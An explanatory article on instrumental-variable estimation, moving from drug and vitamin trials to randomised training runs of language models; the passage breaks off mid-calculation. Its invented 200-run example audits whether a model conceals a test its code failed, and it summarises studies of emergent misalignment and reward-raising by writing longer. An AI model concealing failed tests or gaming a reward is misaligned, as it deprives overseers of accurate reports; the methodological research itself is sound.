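# Instrumental variables for separating a training signal from a model's absorption of it

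## How do trials correct for non-adherence, and what is reward-model training?

An instrumental variable affects who receives a treatment and has no other influence on the result. It lets researchers estimate the treatment's effect even when the people who take it differ in unrecorded ways from those who don't. One example is the distance from a person's home to the nearest college. Living close makes attendance cheaper, so if distance doesn't otherwise affect earnings, comparing people who live near a college with people who live far away helps show how college affects pay. Economists began to develop the technique in the 1920s. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, attributes this to the fact that economists study people, households and firms that choose their own treatments, and those who choose a treatment usually differ from the start from those who don't. Statisticians took a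 strong interest in the method from the 1990s, largely for randomised trials in which some patients do not follow their assignment. In these trials, the random assignment is the instrument.

Training an AI model raises a similar problem. Developers often train a language model against a reward, a numerical score for each response it produces. The model can fail to learn the behaviour the developers wanted the reward to teach, much as a patient can fail to take a prescribed drug. Comparing models that learned the behaviour with models that did not isn't enough to show how the behaviour affects what a model does later. Whether the correction that works for patients also works for models is an open question, and most of the relevant published work addresses it only indirectly.

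### Why patients who adhere are a misleading comparison

The best-known demonstration comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial that enrolled 8,341 male heart attack survivors between 1966 and 1969. The investigators randomly assigned each man to one of five drugs or a placebo, and neither the men nor their doctors knew which. One of the drugs was clofibrate, which alters blood lipids. It made little difference on average, with 20.0% of the men on clofibrate dying within five years, against 20.9% on placebo, according to Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*.

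Those averages combine men who took their capsules with men who didn't. Among the men on clofibrate, 15.0% of those who took at least 80% of their capsules died, compared with 24.6% of the others. This gap alone doesn't show that clofibrate works in people who take it, because the placebo arm had a similar gap. In 1980 the investigators reported that 15.1% of the 1,813 good adherers on placebo died, compared with 28.2% of the 882 poor adherers.

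A placebo can hardly halve a man's risk of dying, so the men who took theirs must have differed from the men who did not. Curt Furberg, in the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, considers possible explanations (adherers may lead healthier lives, or illness may lead a man to stop) and finds none settled. He also cites a later aspirin trial with the same pattern, in which 5.1% of good adherers to placebo died against 22.0% of poor adherers. The figures for aspirin itself were nearly identical, at 6.1% and 21.9%. Statisticians call a feature that influences both adherence and survival a confounder, or an unmeasured confounder if nobody recorded it.

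The obvious remedy is to record more about participants and adjust for it. The 1980 investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics measured before randomisation, but the mortality gap in the placebo arm only shrank from 13.1 percentage points to 9.4. Many trialists concluded that no analysis of adherence could be trusted. Murray and Hernán reanalysed the surviving data and found that part of the problem was how adherence had been coded. The original analysis had set it to zero whenever a man missed a clinic visit, and men tended to miss visits when they were close to death. Murray and Hernán carried forward the last known reading instead. They also adjusted for events during the trial, such as heart failure, angina and new prescriptions, by giving more weight to men whose adherence was unusual for their medical history. The gap fell to 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to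 7.0. Two years later, in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, Murray and Hernán (2018) repeated the analysis with models that accounted for when each man died, and obtained gaps between −0.7 and 4.5 points.

So the confounding in this famous trial turned out to be largely measurable, though some intervals in the second re-analysis are more than ten points wide and leave room for considerable remaining bias. The trial was also unusually well documented, with visits every four months and dozens of variables recorded at each. Adjustment can only correct for confounders that were recorded. Instruments are attractive mainly because they are meant to avoid that requirement.

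### Four estimates from one trial

Analysts of a trial with imperfect adherence have three simple comparisons available.

The *intention-to-treat* comparison sets everyone assigned to the treatment against everyone assigned to the control, regardless of what they actually took. This keeps the groups as they were randomized, so they differ only by chance at the start. Joseph Bell used it as early as 1941 in a trial of a whooping cough vaccine. He reasoned that sorting the children afterwards into vaccinated and unvaccinated would destroy the randomness of the selection. But the result describes the effect of being offered a treatment, which is usually smaller than the effect of taking it.

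An *as-treated* comparison ignores assignment and compares everyone who took the treatment with everyone who did not. A *per-protocol* comparison drops the people who departed from their assignment and compares those who remain. (Murray and Hernán, among others, also use "per-protocol effect" to mean the effect that full adherence would have had. Here "per-protocol" refers only to the simple comparison.) Both comparisons lose the protection of random assignment, because the people who took the treatment selected themselves.

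A trial of vitamin A in northern Sumatra shows how much the answers can differ. The investigators randomly chose villages where young children were to get a supplement, twice a year according to *Cost and efficiency considerations in community‐based trials of vitamin A* (1990). Some children in the chosen villages never received it, and no child in the control villages did. Sommer and Zeger (1991) used the data to introduce a new estimator. Imbens and Rubin (1997) returned to the data in *Bayesian inference for causal effects in randomized experiments with noncompliance*, and Lee, Feller and Rabe-Hesketh (2023) reprint the counts in *Instrumental Variables Analysis of Randomized Experiments with One-Sided Noncompliance*.

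| Group | Children | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned vitamin A and received it | 9,675 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Assigned vitamin A, did not receive it | 2,419 | 34 | 14.1 |
| Assigned to control | 11,588 | 74 | 6.4 |

Children who missed the supplement (middle row) died at more than twice the rate of the control group, which also didn't receive it. A plausible explanation is that they came from poorer, sicker or more remote households and were at high risk to begin with. Missing the supplement is unlikely to have harmed them more than it harmed the controls.

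The as-treated comparison counts these high-risk children as untreated, along with all the controls. That group has 108 deaths among 14,007 children, or 7.7 per 1,000, and vitamin A appears to prevent 6.5 deaths per 1,000. The per-protocol comparison removes the high-risk children from the vitamin A group but not their counterparts from the control group, because nobody knows which control children would have missed the supplement. The resulting estimate is 5.1 deaths prevented per 1,000. The intention-to-treat comparison includes everyone as assigned, with 46 deaths among 12,094 children in the vitamin A group and 74 among 11,588 controls, and its estimate is 2.6 deaths prevented per 1,000.

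Sommer and Zeger estimated the death rate in the missing comparison group, the control children who would have taken vitamin A if offered it. Of the children assigned vitamin A, 80% received it and 20% did not. Because assignment was random, the control villages must have had about the same mix, roughly 9,270 children who would have taken the supplement and 2,318 who would not. If an offer has no effect on a child who never takes it up, the 2,318 would have died at the rate in the middle row, 14.1 per 1,000, which accounts for about 33 of the 74 control deaths. The other 41 deaths were among the 9,270, a rate of 4.5 per 1,000. Comparing the treated children's rate of 1.2 with this rate gives 3.2 deaths prevented per 1,000.

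Dividing the intention-to-treat difference (2.58) by the share of participants who took the supplement because of their assignment (0.80) gives the same number in fewer steps.

| Comparison | Calculation (deaths per 1,000) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| As-treated | 1.24 − 7.71 | −6.5 |
| Per-protocol | 1.24 − 6.39 | −5.1 |
| Intention-to-treat | 3.80 − 6.39 | −2.6 |
| Instrumental variable | −2.58 ÷ 0.80 | −3.2 |

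The two comparisons based on what children actually took overstate the benefit, giving figures 1.5 to 2 times as large as the instrumental-variable estimate. When Lee and colleagues fitted a full probability model to the counts, they also got 3.2, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 5.1. The real range is probably wider, because their model treats each child as independent but the trial randomized whole villages.

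### Potential outcomes and compliance types

The arithmetic rests on what statisticians call potential outcomes, a way of describing causes. $Z$ is the assignment, with $Z=1$ for treatment and $Z=0$ for control, $D$ is what a unit actually takes, and $Y$ is the outcome. Each unit has two potential values of $D$. It would take $D(1)$ if assigned to treatment and $D(0)$ if assigned to control. It also has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ if it takes the treatment and $Y(0)$ if it does not. The effect of the treatment on that unit is $Y(1)-Y(0)$. Nobody ever observes this difference, because a unit cannot both take the treatment and go without it, so data can supply at most averages over groups.

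The pair $D(0), D(1)$ sorts all units into four compliance types.

| Type | Takes treatment under control, $D(0)$ | Takes treatment under treatment, $D(1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | no | yes |
| Always-taker | yes | yes |
| Never-taker | no | no |
| Defier | yes | no |

A unit's type is fixed before the draw and is partly hidden. A patient in the treatment group who takes the drug may be a complier or an always-taker. One in the control group who goes without may be a complier or a never-taker. Papazoglou, Waddingham and Young (2025), in *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance*, warn against confusing "observed compliers", the people who did what they were told, with compliers in this stricter sense. A per-protocol analysis compares observed compliers, who include always-takers and never-takers. In Sumatra no control child could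 get the supplement, so there were no always-takers or defiers, and every assigned child who received vitamin A was a true complier.

### What the method assumes

Five assumptions turn the division into an estimate of a causal effect.

*Independence* requires that assignment have no connection with the potential outcomes or with the compliance types. A fair random draw secures this.

*Relevance* requires that assignment change whether some units take the treatment. The first stage is the difference between the two assigned groups in the share taking the treatment, and in Sumatra it was 0.80. Unlike most of the other conditions, relevance can be checked directly, since both shares are in the data.

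*Exclusion* requires that assignment affect the outcome only through the treatment taken. A never-taker's outcome must therefore be the same in either group. Random assignment does not guarantee this, as Imbens and Angrist (1994) point out in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, the paper that proved the central result. They discuss a study of military service and earnings that used the Vietnam draft lottery as its instrument. The lottery numbers were random, but if men with unlucky numbers stayed in college to avoid the draft, the numbers would have affected earnings through education as well as through military service. Drug trials rely mainly on blinding to prevent assignment from affecting outcomes in such additional ways.

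*Monotonicity* requires that there be no defiers, people who would take the treatment if assigned to control but refuse it if assigned to treatment. An experimenter can guarantee this by denying the control group access to the treatment, as in Sumatra. Imbens and Angrist illustrate how monotonicity can fail with two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. One admits more people than the other, and applicants are assigned to them by chance, so the assignment could serve as an instrument. Monotonicity would then require the more lenient official to accept every applicant the stricter one would have accepted. This is unlikely if the two weigh several criteria differently, even though one has a higher overall admission rate.

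*No interference* requires that one unit's assignment not affect other units' outcomes. Vaccines are the usual counterexample, since vaccinating a child also protects the neighbours. Imbens describes a job-training experiment in which the researchers varied how many people in a local labour market received the programme, and the average effect changed substantially with that number.

Exclusion is hard to defend in most trials, and so is monotonicity when the control group can get the treatment. No amount of data from such a trial can prove either assumption, so an analyst has to argue for both from knowledge of the case.

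### Why the ratio equals the complier average effect

Let $p_c$, $p_a$, $p_n$ and $p_d$ be the shares of compliers, always-takers, never-takers and defiers. Let $\tau_c$ and $\tau_d$ be the average treatment effect, $Y(1)-Y(0)$, among compliers and defiers.

Begin with the intention-to-treat effect, the difference in average outcome between the two assigned groups. By independence, both groups contain the four types in the same proportions, so the difference is a weighted sum of what assignment does to each type. Assignment changes nothing that always-takers or never-takers take, and by exclusion it therefore changes nothing in their outcomes. They contribute zero. Compliers move from no treatment to treatment and contribute $p_c\tau_c$. Defiers move the other way and contribute $-p_d\tau_d$. Hence

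$$E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]=p_c\,\tau_c-p_d\,\tau_d .$$

The same reasoning applied to the treatment taken gives the first stage:

$$E[D\mid Z=1]-E[D\mid Z=0]=p_c-p_d .$$

Monotonicity sets $p_d$ to zero. Dividing the top line by the bottom one then leaves

$$\frac{E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]}{E[D\mid Z=1]-E[D\mid Z=0]}=\tau_c ,$$

the average effect of the treatment among compliers. This is the complier average effect, which economists call the local average treatment effect. Nothing in the derivation mentions the confounders. They may be as strong as one likes, because the calculation never compares people who took the treatment with people who did not.

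The equations also show that defiers can make the ratio misleading. In an invented population, 60% are compliers who each gain 1 point from the treatment, 20% are defiers who each gain 3, and the rest never take it. The intention-to-treat effect is $0.6\times1-0.2\times3=0$, so the ratio is also zero, even though the treatment benefits everyone who takes it.

A small first stage also magnifies any error in the numerator, because the ratio divides by it. Hernán and Robins (2006), in *Instruments for Causal Inference*, examine a study of two classes of painkiller and stomach bleeding that used each doctor's previous prescription as the instrument. The first stage was about 0.23, and dividing by it multiplies any bias by 4.4. The instrumental-variable estimate was −1.81 bleeds per 100 patients. A randomised trial of the same question had found −0.47, and the unadjusted comparison gave 0.10,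 which was closer to the trial's result. Hernán and Robins suspect a breach of exclusion, perhaps because doctors who favoured one class also prescribed drugs to protect the stomach, but they allow that chance or the different ages of the patients could explain the gap.

The theorem covers treatments that a unit either takes or does not, but many treatments can be taken in part. In simulations modelled on a trial of a breathing device for pregnant women with sleep apnoea, Papazoglou and colleagues found the ratio unbiased for the complier effect whenever adherence was all or nothing. With partial adherence, neither the ratio nor the per-protocol comparison was reliably better. The ratio had less bias when participants in better condition always received the treatment and those in worse condition always received the control, or the reverse. The per-protocol comparison had less bias when either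 participants in good condition or those in bad condition never received the treatment. Treatments that a patient must keep up for years are also harder to analyse. Murray and Hernán accept the instrumental-variable method for a one-off procedure such as a bowel screening but think it needs "extreme assumptions" for a daily drug, because adherence can then change in response to how the patient is doing.

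The instrumental-variable estimate applies only to compliers, whom no one can identify individually and who may not be the group of most interest.

### Training against a reward model

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. Developers then usually train it further on examples of good answers. The resulting model can follow instructions reasonably well, but examples alone are a poor way to show it which of two acceptable answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was designed to teach the model these preferences, and it has three stages.

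The developers first collect preferences. The model writes two responses to a prompt $x$, and a person, or now often another model, picks the better one. This produces a large set of triples, each containing the prompt, the preferred response $a^{+}$ and the rejected response $a^{-}$.

Next they train a reward model on these judgements. This is usually a copy of the language model with its final layer changed to output a single score, $r(x,a)$, for a prompt and a response. The scores have no natural scale, so they are interpreted using the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a judge prefers one response over another with a probability given by the logistic function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, where $t$ is the first response's score minus the second's. Equal scores mean an even chance. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Training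 adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

In the last stage the reward model takes over from the judges. The model in training, which researchers call the policy and write as $\pi_\theta$, produces responses to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores each one, and an optimisation algorithm nudges the policy's internal parameters $\theta$ so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Left to run freely this goes wrong. The reward model learned from responses that the starting model tended to write, and its scores are trustworthy only for text of roughly that kind. A policy that moves far enough away will sooner or later hit on responses that score highly and that no judge would like. The usual objective therefore contains a penalty for drifting from the starting model, called the reference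 model and written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,a)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the probabilities match and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

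For a given reward, the best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,a)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference model gives them equal probability, and one scores 1 point higher. The best policy then gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 98% of the time with $\beta=0.25$. Training only approximates this policy, because it uses a limited number of steps, prompts and sampled responses.

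The policy receives one number per response, with no information about why the judges preferred some responses over others. If they liked accurate answers, and the accurate answers in the data also happened to be longer, a policy can raise its score by becoming more accurate or by writing more. Two runs assigned the same reward, as patients in a trial are assigned the same treatment, could end with similar scores but different dispositions.

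### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, rests on the formula for the ideal policy just given. If the ideal policy equals the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, then one can turn the equation around and read the reward off the policy. Up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, $r(x,a)$ equals $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(a\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\big)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. What remains is an objective that needs the preference pairs and the two models' probabilities, and nothing else:

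$$\min_{\theta}\;\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,a^{+},a^{-})}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{-}\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Training pushes the policy to raise the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, more than that of the rejected one. Because the objective depends only on the gap between these two changes, it can improve even when the preferred response becomes less likely, if the rejected response falls further.

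In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, and the policy generates no responses during training. In RLHF, a reward model scores new responses as the policy changes, so an experimenter can vary the training signal by swapping the reward model while keeping the prompts and procedure the same. DPO has no separate reward model to swap, so the experimenter must change the preference labels instead.

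## What are assignment, adherence and outcome when the patient is a model?

A trial of a training signal would assign each training run by coin toss to either an informative reward, which favours the behaviour the developers want, or placebo training. The placebo runs would use the same prompts, number of steps and optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters), but their reward would carry no information about that behaviour. One way to make such a reward would be to shuffle the scores at random among the responses. After training, the experimenter would test whether each model has taken up the behaviour, and later measure something else that taking it up might affect.

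| Part of the trial | In a drug trial | In a training trial |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A patient | A training run, or something smaller |
| Assignment, $Z$ | Drug or placebo, by random draw | Informative reward or placebo training, by random draw |
| Treatment taken, $D$ | Whether the patient takes the drug | Absorption, meaning whether the model takes up the rewarded behaviour |
| Outcome, $Y$ | Death within five years, say | A later behaviour, such as failing an audit |
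| Unmeasured confounder, $U$ | Unrecorded illness or habits | Unrecorded features of the model that affect both absorption and outcome |

Adherence has the loosest counterpart. A patient must swallow a capsule before it can work, and a nurse can count the capsules left in the bottle. A training run has no such step. Every run assigned the informative reward receives all of it, but the model's response varies. Absorption is therefore more like the level of a drug in a patient's blood than the number of capsules taken. The instrumental-variable calculation still works with such a variable if relevance and exclusion hold. Exclusion is harder to defend here, because absorption is only one of many changes the same training makes to the same parameters.

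The compliance types carry over directly to training runs. A complier is a run that would end with the behaviour only under the informative reward, and an always-taker is one that would end with it either way, perhaps because the starting model already behaved like that.

### Four choices of unit

In medicine the unit is nearly always obvious. In training, an experimenter could toss the coin at several levels.

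| Unit | What differs by assignment | What absorption means | Independent units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | The reward for the entire run | The finished model shows the behaviour on new prompts | One per run |
| Branched checkpoint | The reward for each of two copies of a half-trained model | The same, tested in each copy | One per independently trained checkpoint |
| Prompt | Whether responses to this prompt get informative scores | The model shows the behaviour on this prompt and close variants | Possibly little more than one per run |
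| Preference pair | Whether the pair keeps the judge's label or gets a random one | The model favours the response the judge preferred | Possibly little more than one per run |

Whole runs give the cleanest comparison, because two runs on separate copies of a model share nothing once training begins. Wankmüller (2022), in *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP*, argued for a unit at least this large. Researchers in natural language processing often train a handful of models and conclude that one method beats another. Wankmüller compared this to treating one person, leaving a different person untreated, and crediting the treatment with the difference between them. Her unit is the "processing system", the whole pipeline from pretraining to the final task. She recommends that researchers define a population of such systems, draw a random sample, and either run each system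 once with each method or randomly assign each system to one method. Her design doesn't need to correct for non-adherence, since a system assigned a method does use it. Non-adherence matters only when the question is about a disposition that the method was supposed to instil.

Whole runs are expensive. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues note in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) that training a frontier language model takes tens of thousands of processors, so its developers can often train it only once. Large sets of independent runs exist mainly for small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing five, giving ten random seeds at each of five model sizes, the largest with 410 million parameters. (A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data.) Fine-tuning costs much less, but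 a study can still need many runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the data sets or recipes they compared. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 runs per group, and detecting one of 3.2 points about 40.

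Branching takes less compute. The experimenter saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through training, and continues training from it twice, once under each assignment. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) used this design to study a brief increase in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero. The two branches started from the same parameters and optimiser state and used the same batches in the same order. Before measuring anything, the researchers ran the control branch twice from each of three checkpoints and required the results to match bit for bit. They repeated the comparison three times per checkpoint but counted only different checkpoints as independent. They gave each checkpoint its own seeds, because a shared schedule would have fed every checkpoint the same batches and linked checkpoints that the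 analysis treats as independent.

In a branched run, unlike in a drug trial, the experimenter observes the same checkpoint under both assignments. This reveals both $D(0)$ and $D(1)$, and therefore the checkpoint's compliance type. One could then average the difference in outcomes over the known compliers, without dividing by the effect of assignment on adherence. Attributing that difference to absorption would still require the exclusion restriction.

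The matching is also less exact for reinforcement learning than for training on fixed data. A policy generates its own training responses, so once the two rewards have made the branches diverge, they learn from different text even if they share a seed. A checkpoint that complies under one seed might not comply under another. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) sets out a general protocol for branched comparisons that matches the data order only for a set window after the split. It also reports that true causal contrasts remain uncommon in papers on supervised training, so even the simpler version of this design has rarely been used.

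Each unit randomised in a trial needs its own outcome. König and colleagues describe randomising within a single run as suitable when the run contains many similar units that an experimenter can treat independently and that have separate outcomes. Preference pairs don't meet the last condition when the outcome is the model's result on a later audit. A run may use tens of thousands of pairs, but it produces only one audited model, and the audit result can't be divided among the pairs. Randomising pairs within one run therefore doesn't create a large trial.

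Researchers who use small units have therefore studied outcomes that attach to each piece of data. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, measured how much training on a piece of text improves a model's ability to predict that text. They grouped texts by batch, the set that the model processes in one training step, and compared each batch with text held out of training. Their method is called difference-in-differences. Let $\bar Y_c(g)$ be the average log-likelihood that the model at checkpoint $c$ gives to the texts it trained on at step $g$, and let $\bar Y_c(\infty)$ be the same average for held-out texts. The estimate of memorisation is

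$$\big[\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big]-\big[\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big].$$

The first bracket is the improvement on the batch since just before the model trained on it. The second is the improvement on held-out text over the same period, which reflects the model's general progress. If the batch improves by 0.5 and the held-out text by 0.3, the remaining 0.2 counts as memorisation. This estimate is valid if training has no effect on a batch before the model reaches it, and if the batch, without being trained on, would have improved at the same rate as the held-out text. Lesci and colleagues found that larger Pythia models memorised more strongly and persistently, and that learning rate and data order also affected memorisation.

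Memorising a text is a simple form of absorbing it, so in the terms of a trial this work estimates something like a first stage, the effect of assignment on uptake. It doesn't estimate the effects of uptake itself. The small unit also has the advantage that the result describes one particular model, whereas an average over many runs would describe a training recipe.

### Why thousands of pairs are not thousands of patients

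All the examples in a run train one set of parameters. What the model learns from one example can change how it handles the others, which breaks the assumption of no interference. König and colleagues say this problem has received little discussion in research that draws causal conclusions from a single run.

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences for tests of whether a given text was in a model's training data. If researchers train a separate model for each text, including or excluding it at random, they have an ordinary randomised trial. If they randomly include many texts in one run, each text can affect the results for the others. The average difference still has a causal meaning because inclusion is random, but adding more texts no longer guarantees that the estimate settles on the right value. To restore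 that guarantee, Even and colleagues assume that the training algorithm is stable, meaning that replacing any one example makes little difference to the model.

Stability would not solve the problem for a study of dispositions. Suppose an experimenter gives half the pairs in a run informative labels and half random ones, and the informative half teaches the model to admit its mistakes. The better the model generalises, the smaller the difference in how often it admits mistakes on prompts from the two halves. If it generalises well, that difference will be close to zero, and the first stage will seem to have failed even though the training worked.

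Training examples interfere with one another more when they are similar. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) analyses mathematically how far a model comes to favour each preferred response during DPO training, and shows that two preference pairs strongly influence each other when the model's internal representations of them are highly correlated. Experimental results are consistent with this. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once while pretraining a single model, on subjects as different as mathematical reasoning, memorisation and data poisoning. To check for interference, they briefly trained an intermediate checkpoint on the data from one experiment at a time and measured the outcomes of all ten. They found no evidence that the experiments affected one another. The same test on standard benchmarks showed large effects. For example,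 training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge set by 6.2 percentage points. Preference pairs chosen to teach a single behaviour are much more like these two sets of science questions than like ten unrelated experiments.

Medical researchers face the same problem with infectious disease and often randomise whole communities in response. *A Bayesian Machine Learning Approach to Direct and Spillover Effects* (Bhandari, Li and Daniels, 2026) reanalyses a Kenyan trial that assigned schools to deworming treatment. Treating one child can reduce the parasites that reach the others. The sample has 2,383 pupils but only 49 schools. In the treatment schools, 157 of 871 pupils did not take the medicine. At follow-up, 27.2% of pupils in the treatment schools had a moderate or heavy infection, compared with 52.2% in the control schools.

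Dividing this 25-point difference by the 82% who took the medicine gives about 30 points. The division assumes that assignment had no effect on pupils who didn't take the medicine. If those pupils benefited from their schoolmates' treatment, the 30-point figure overstates the medicine's effect on the child who takes it. Bhandari and colleagues need further assumptions to separate the effect of a pupil's own treatment from that of schoolmates' treatment, and they attribute more of the benefit to the pupil's own.

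The school is the counterpart of the training run, and the pupils are its prompts or pairs. If an experimenter assigns whole runs, interference inside a run becomes part of what the assignment does, and the comparison between runs stays valid. The price is a much smaller sample. When all $m$ units in each of $J$ clusters share an assignment, a standard formula gives the number of independent units that they are worth:

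$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Jm}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two units in the same cluster. Take an invented case with 10 runs, 10,000 pairs in each and a correlation of only 0.05. The 100,000 pairs are worth about 200 independent ones, and adding more pairs to each run would barely raise that number. With just one run in each group, even the formula is no help, because any difference between the two runs could come from their seeds.

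Interference can also change compliance types. *A Bayesian Analysis of Two-Stage Randomized Experiments* (2021) studies trials that first randomise the share of people to treat in each cluster and then randomise individuals within it. A person might refuse a treatment that few neighbours receive and accept it when most of them do. With two possible shares, each person has a compliance type for each, which gives sixteen combinations, or nine without defiers. Similarly, a model might ignore a preference pair's informative label when most of the other labels are noise and learn from it when most are informative. An experimenter could look for this by randomly varying the share of informative labels between runs.

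### Why models that absorb differ from models that do not

Models that absorb a signal select themselves, as patients who adhere do, and they can differ greatly from the others before training starts.

The base model is one source. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave identical reinforcement learning to two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both models began with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its work and abandoned approaches that failed, which Llama rarely did. When Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, it improved as much as Qwen. Examples of the same habits that reached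 wrong answers worked just as well, but control examples with empty reasoning left Llama at 30–35%.

*OctoThinker* (2025) reports a similar divergence between the two families in mathematics, where the Llama model's responses reached the maximum length and became repetitive. A habit of self-checking could plausibly help a model both absorb a reward and pass a later audit, regardless of what the reward taught it. An analyst who compared absorbers with non-absorbers would then credit absorption with some of the benefit of self-checking.

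Capability and earlier training raise the same concern. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on the same code with two seeds each, and only two models showed the effect with both seeds. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and across the models the effect grew with size (a correlation of 0.67). Models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, even after adjustment for size, though they caution that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

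Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activations on the test questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Neither study used a reward model, but both suggest that features present before training help determine the effects of training. The same features could easily affect an audit.

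Comparing different companies' models would be worse still. König and colleagues give the example of newer models that need less computation to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures might explain this, but so might training data that increasingly resemble the benchmarks, and both have changed over the same years. Adjusting for the data requires a record of what each model was trained on, which many developers do not publish.

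An experimenter can remove most of these confounders by starting every run from one checkpoint, so that base model, size and earlier training are the same. The seed still varies, and it can change the result. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, the misalignment was statistically significant with one seed and not with the other. Some behaviours vary less. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, for example, three runs differed in accuracy but all wrote their reasoning in Greek every time. Where seeds matter, a run that happens to learn well early might both absorb the signal and do better on the audit for unrelated reasons. Using one checkpoint also limits the conclusion to that checkpoint.

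### An invented trial of 200 runs

A literature search up to early December 2026 found no study that randomly assigns training runs to a reward, measures absorption and estimates the effect among compliers. König and colleagues list instrumental variables among the available tools but report that researchers comparing existing models have made surprisingly little use of causal methods.

The two closest papers use students and responses as their units, rather than models. *The GPT Surprise* (2024) estimates a complier effect for students in a large coding class, using an offer of access to GPT-4 as the instrument. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes an instrument for preference data, using randomly assigned templates to fix each response's format so that analysts can separate its quality from features such as length.

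The numbers below are therefore invented. Suppose developers want a model to admit its mistakes, and they carry out 200 training runs, half with an informative reward and half with placebo training. A run counts as having absorbed the signal if the finished model admits most of the errors that testers plant in new conversations. Auditors later have the model work on software, and it fails the audit if it conceals a test that its code did not pass.

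| Group | Runs | Failed the audit | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative reward, absorbed | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Informative reward, did not absorb | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| *Informative reward, all* | *100* | *30* | *30%* |
| Placebo training, absorbed | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Placebo training, did not absorb | 90 | 49 | 54% |
| *Placebo training, all* | *100* | *50* | *50%* |

The comparisons used for the vitamin A trial give these results:

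| Comparison | Calculation | Difference in failure rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| As-treated | 7/70 − 73/130 | −46 |
| Per-protocol | 6/60 − 49/90 | −44 |
| Intention-to-treat | 30/100 − 50/100 | −20 |
| Instrumental variable | −20 ÷ 0.50 | −40 |

The 0.50 in the last row is the first stage, 60% minus 10%.

Explaining the −40 requires the failure rate of each compliance type, but the groups in the table mix the types. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) makes the general point that knowing the share of compliers is not enough to know their average outcomes. The exclusion restriction supplies the missing information, and the calculation also assumes that there are no defiers.

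Under placebo training, only always-takers absorb the signal. They make up 10 of the 100 runs, and 1 of those 10 failed. Never-takers are the only runs that do not absorb it under the informative reward. They make up 40 of the 100 runs, and 24 of those 40 failed. The remaining 50% are compliers. Because assignment is random, both groups should contain about the same mix of the three types, and the example treats the mix as exactly the same.

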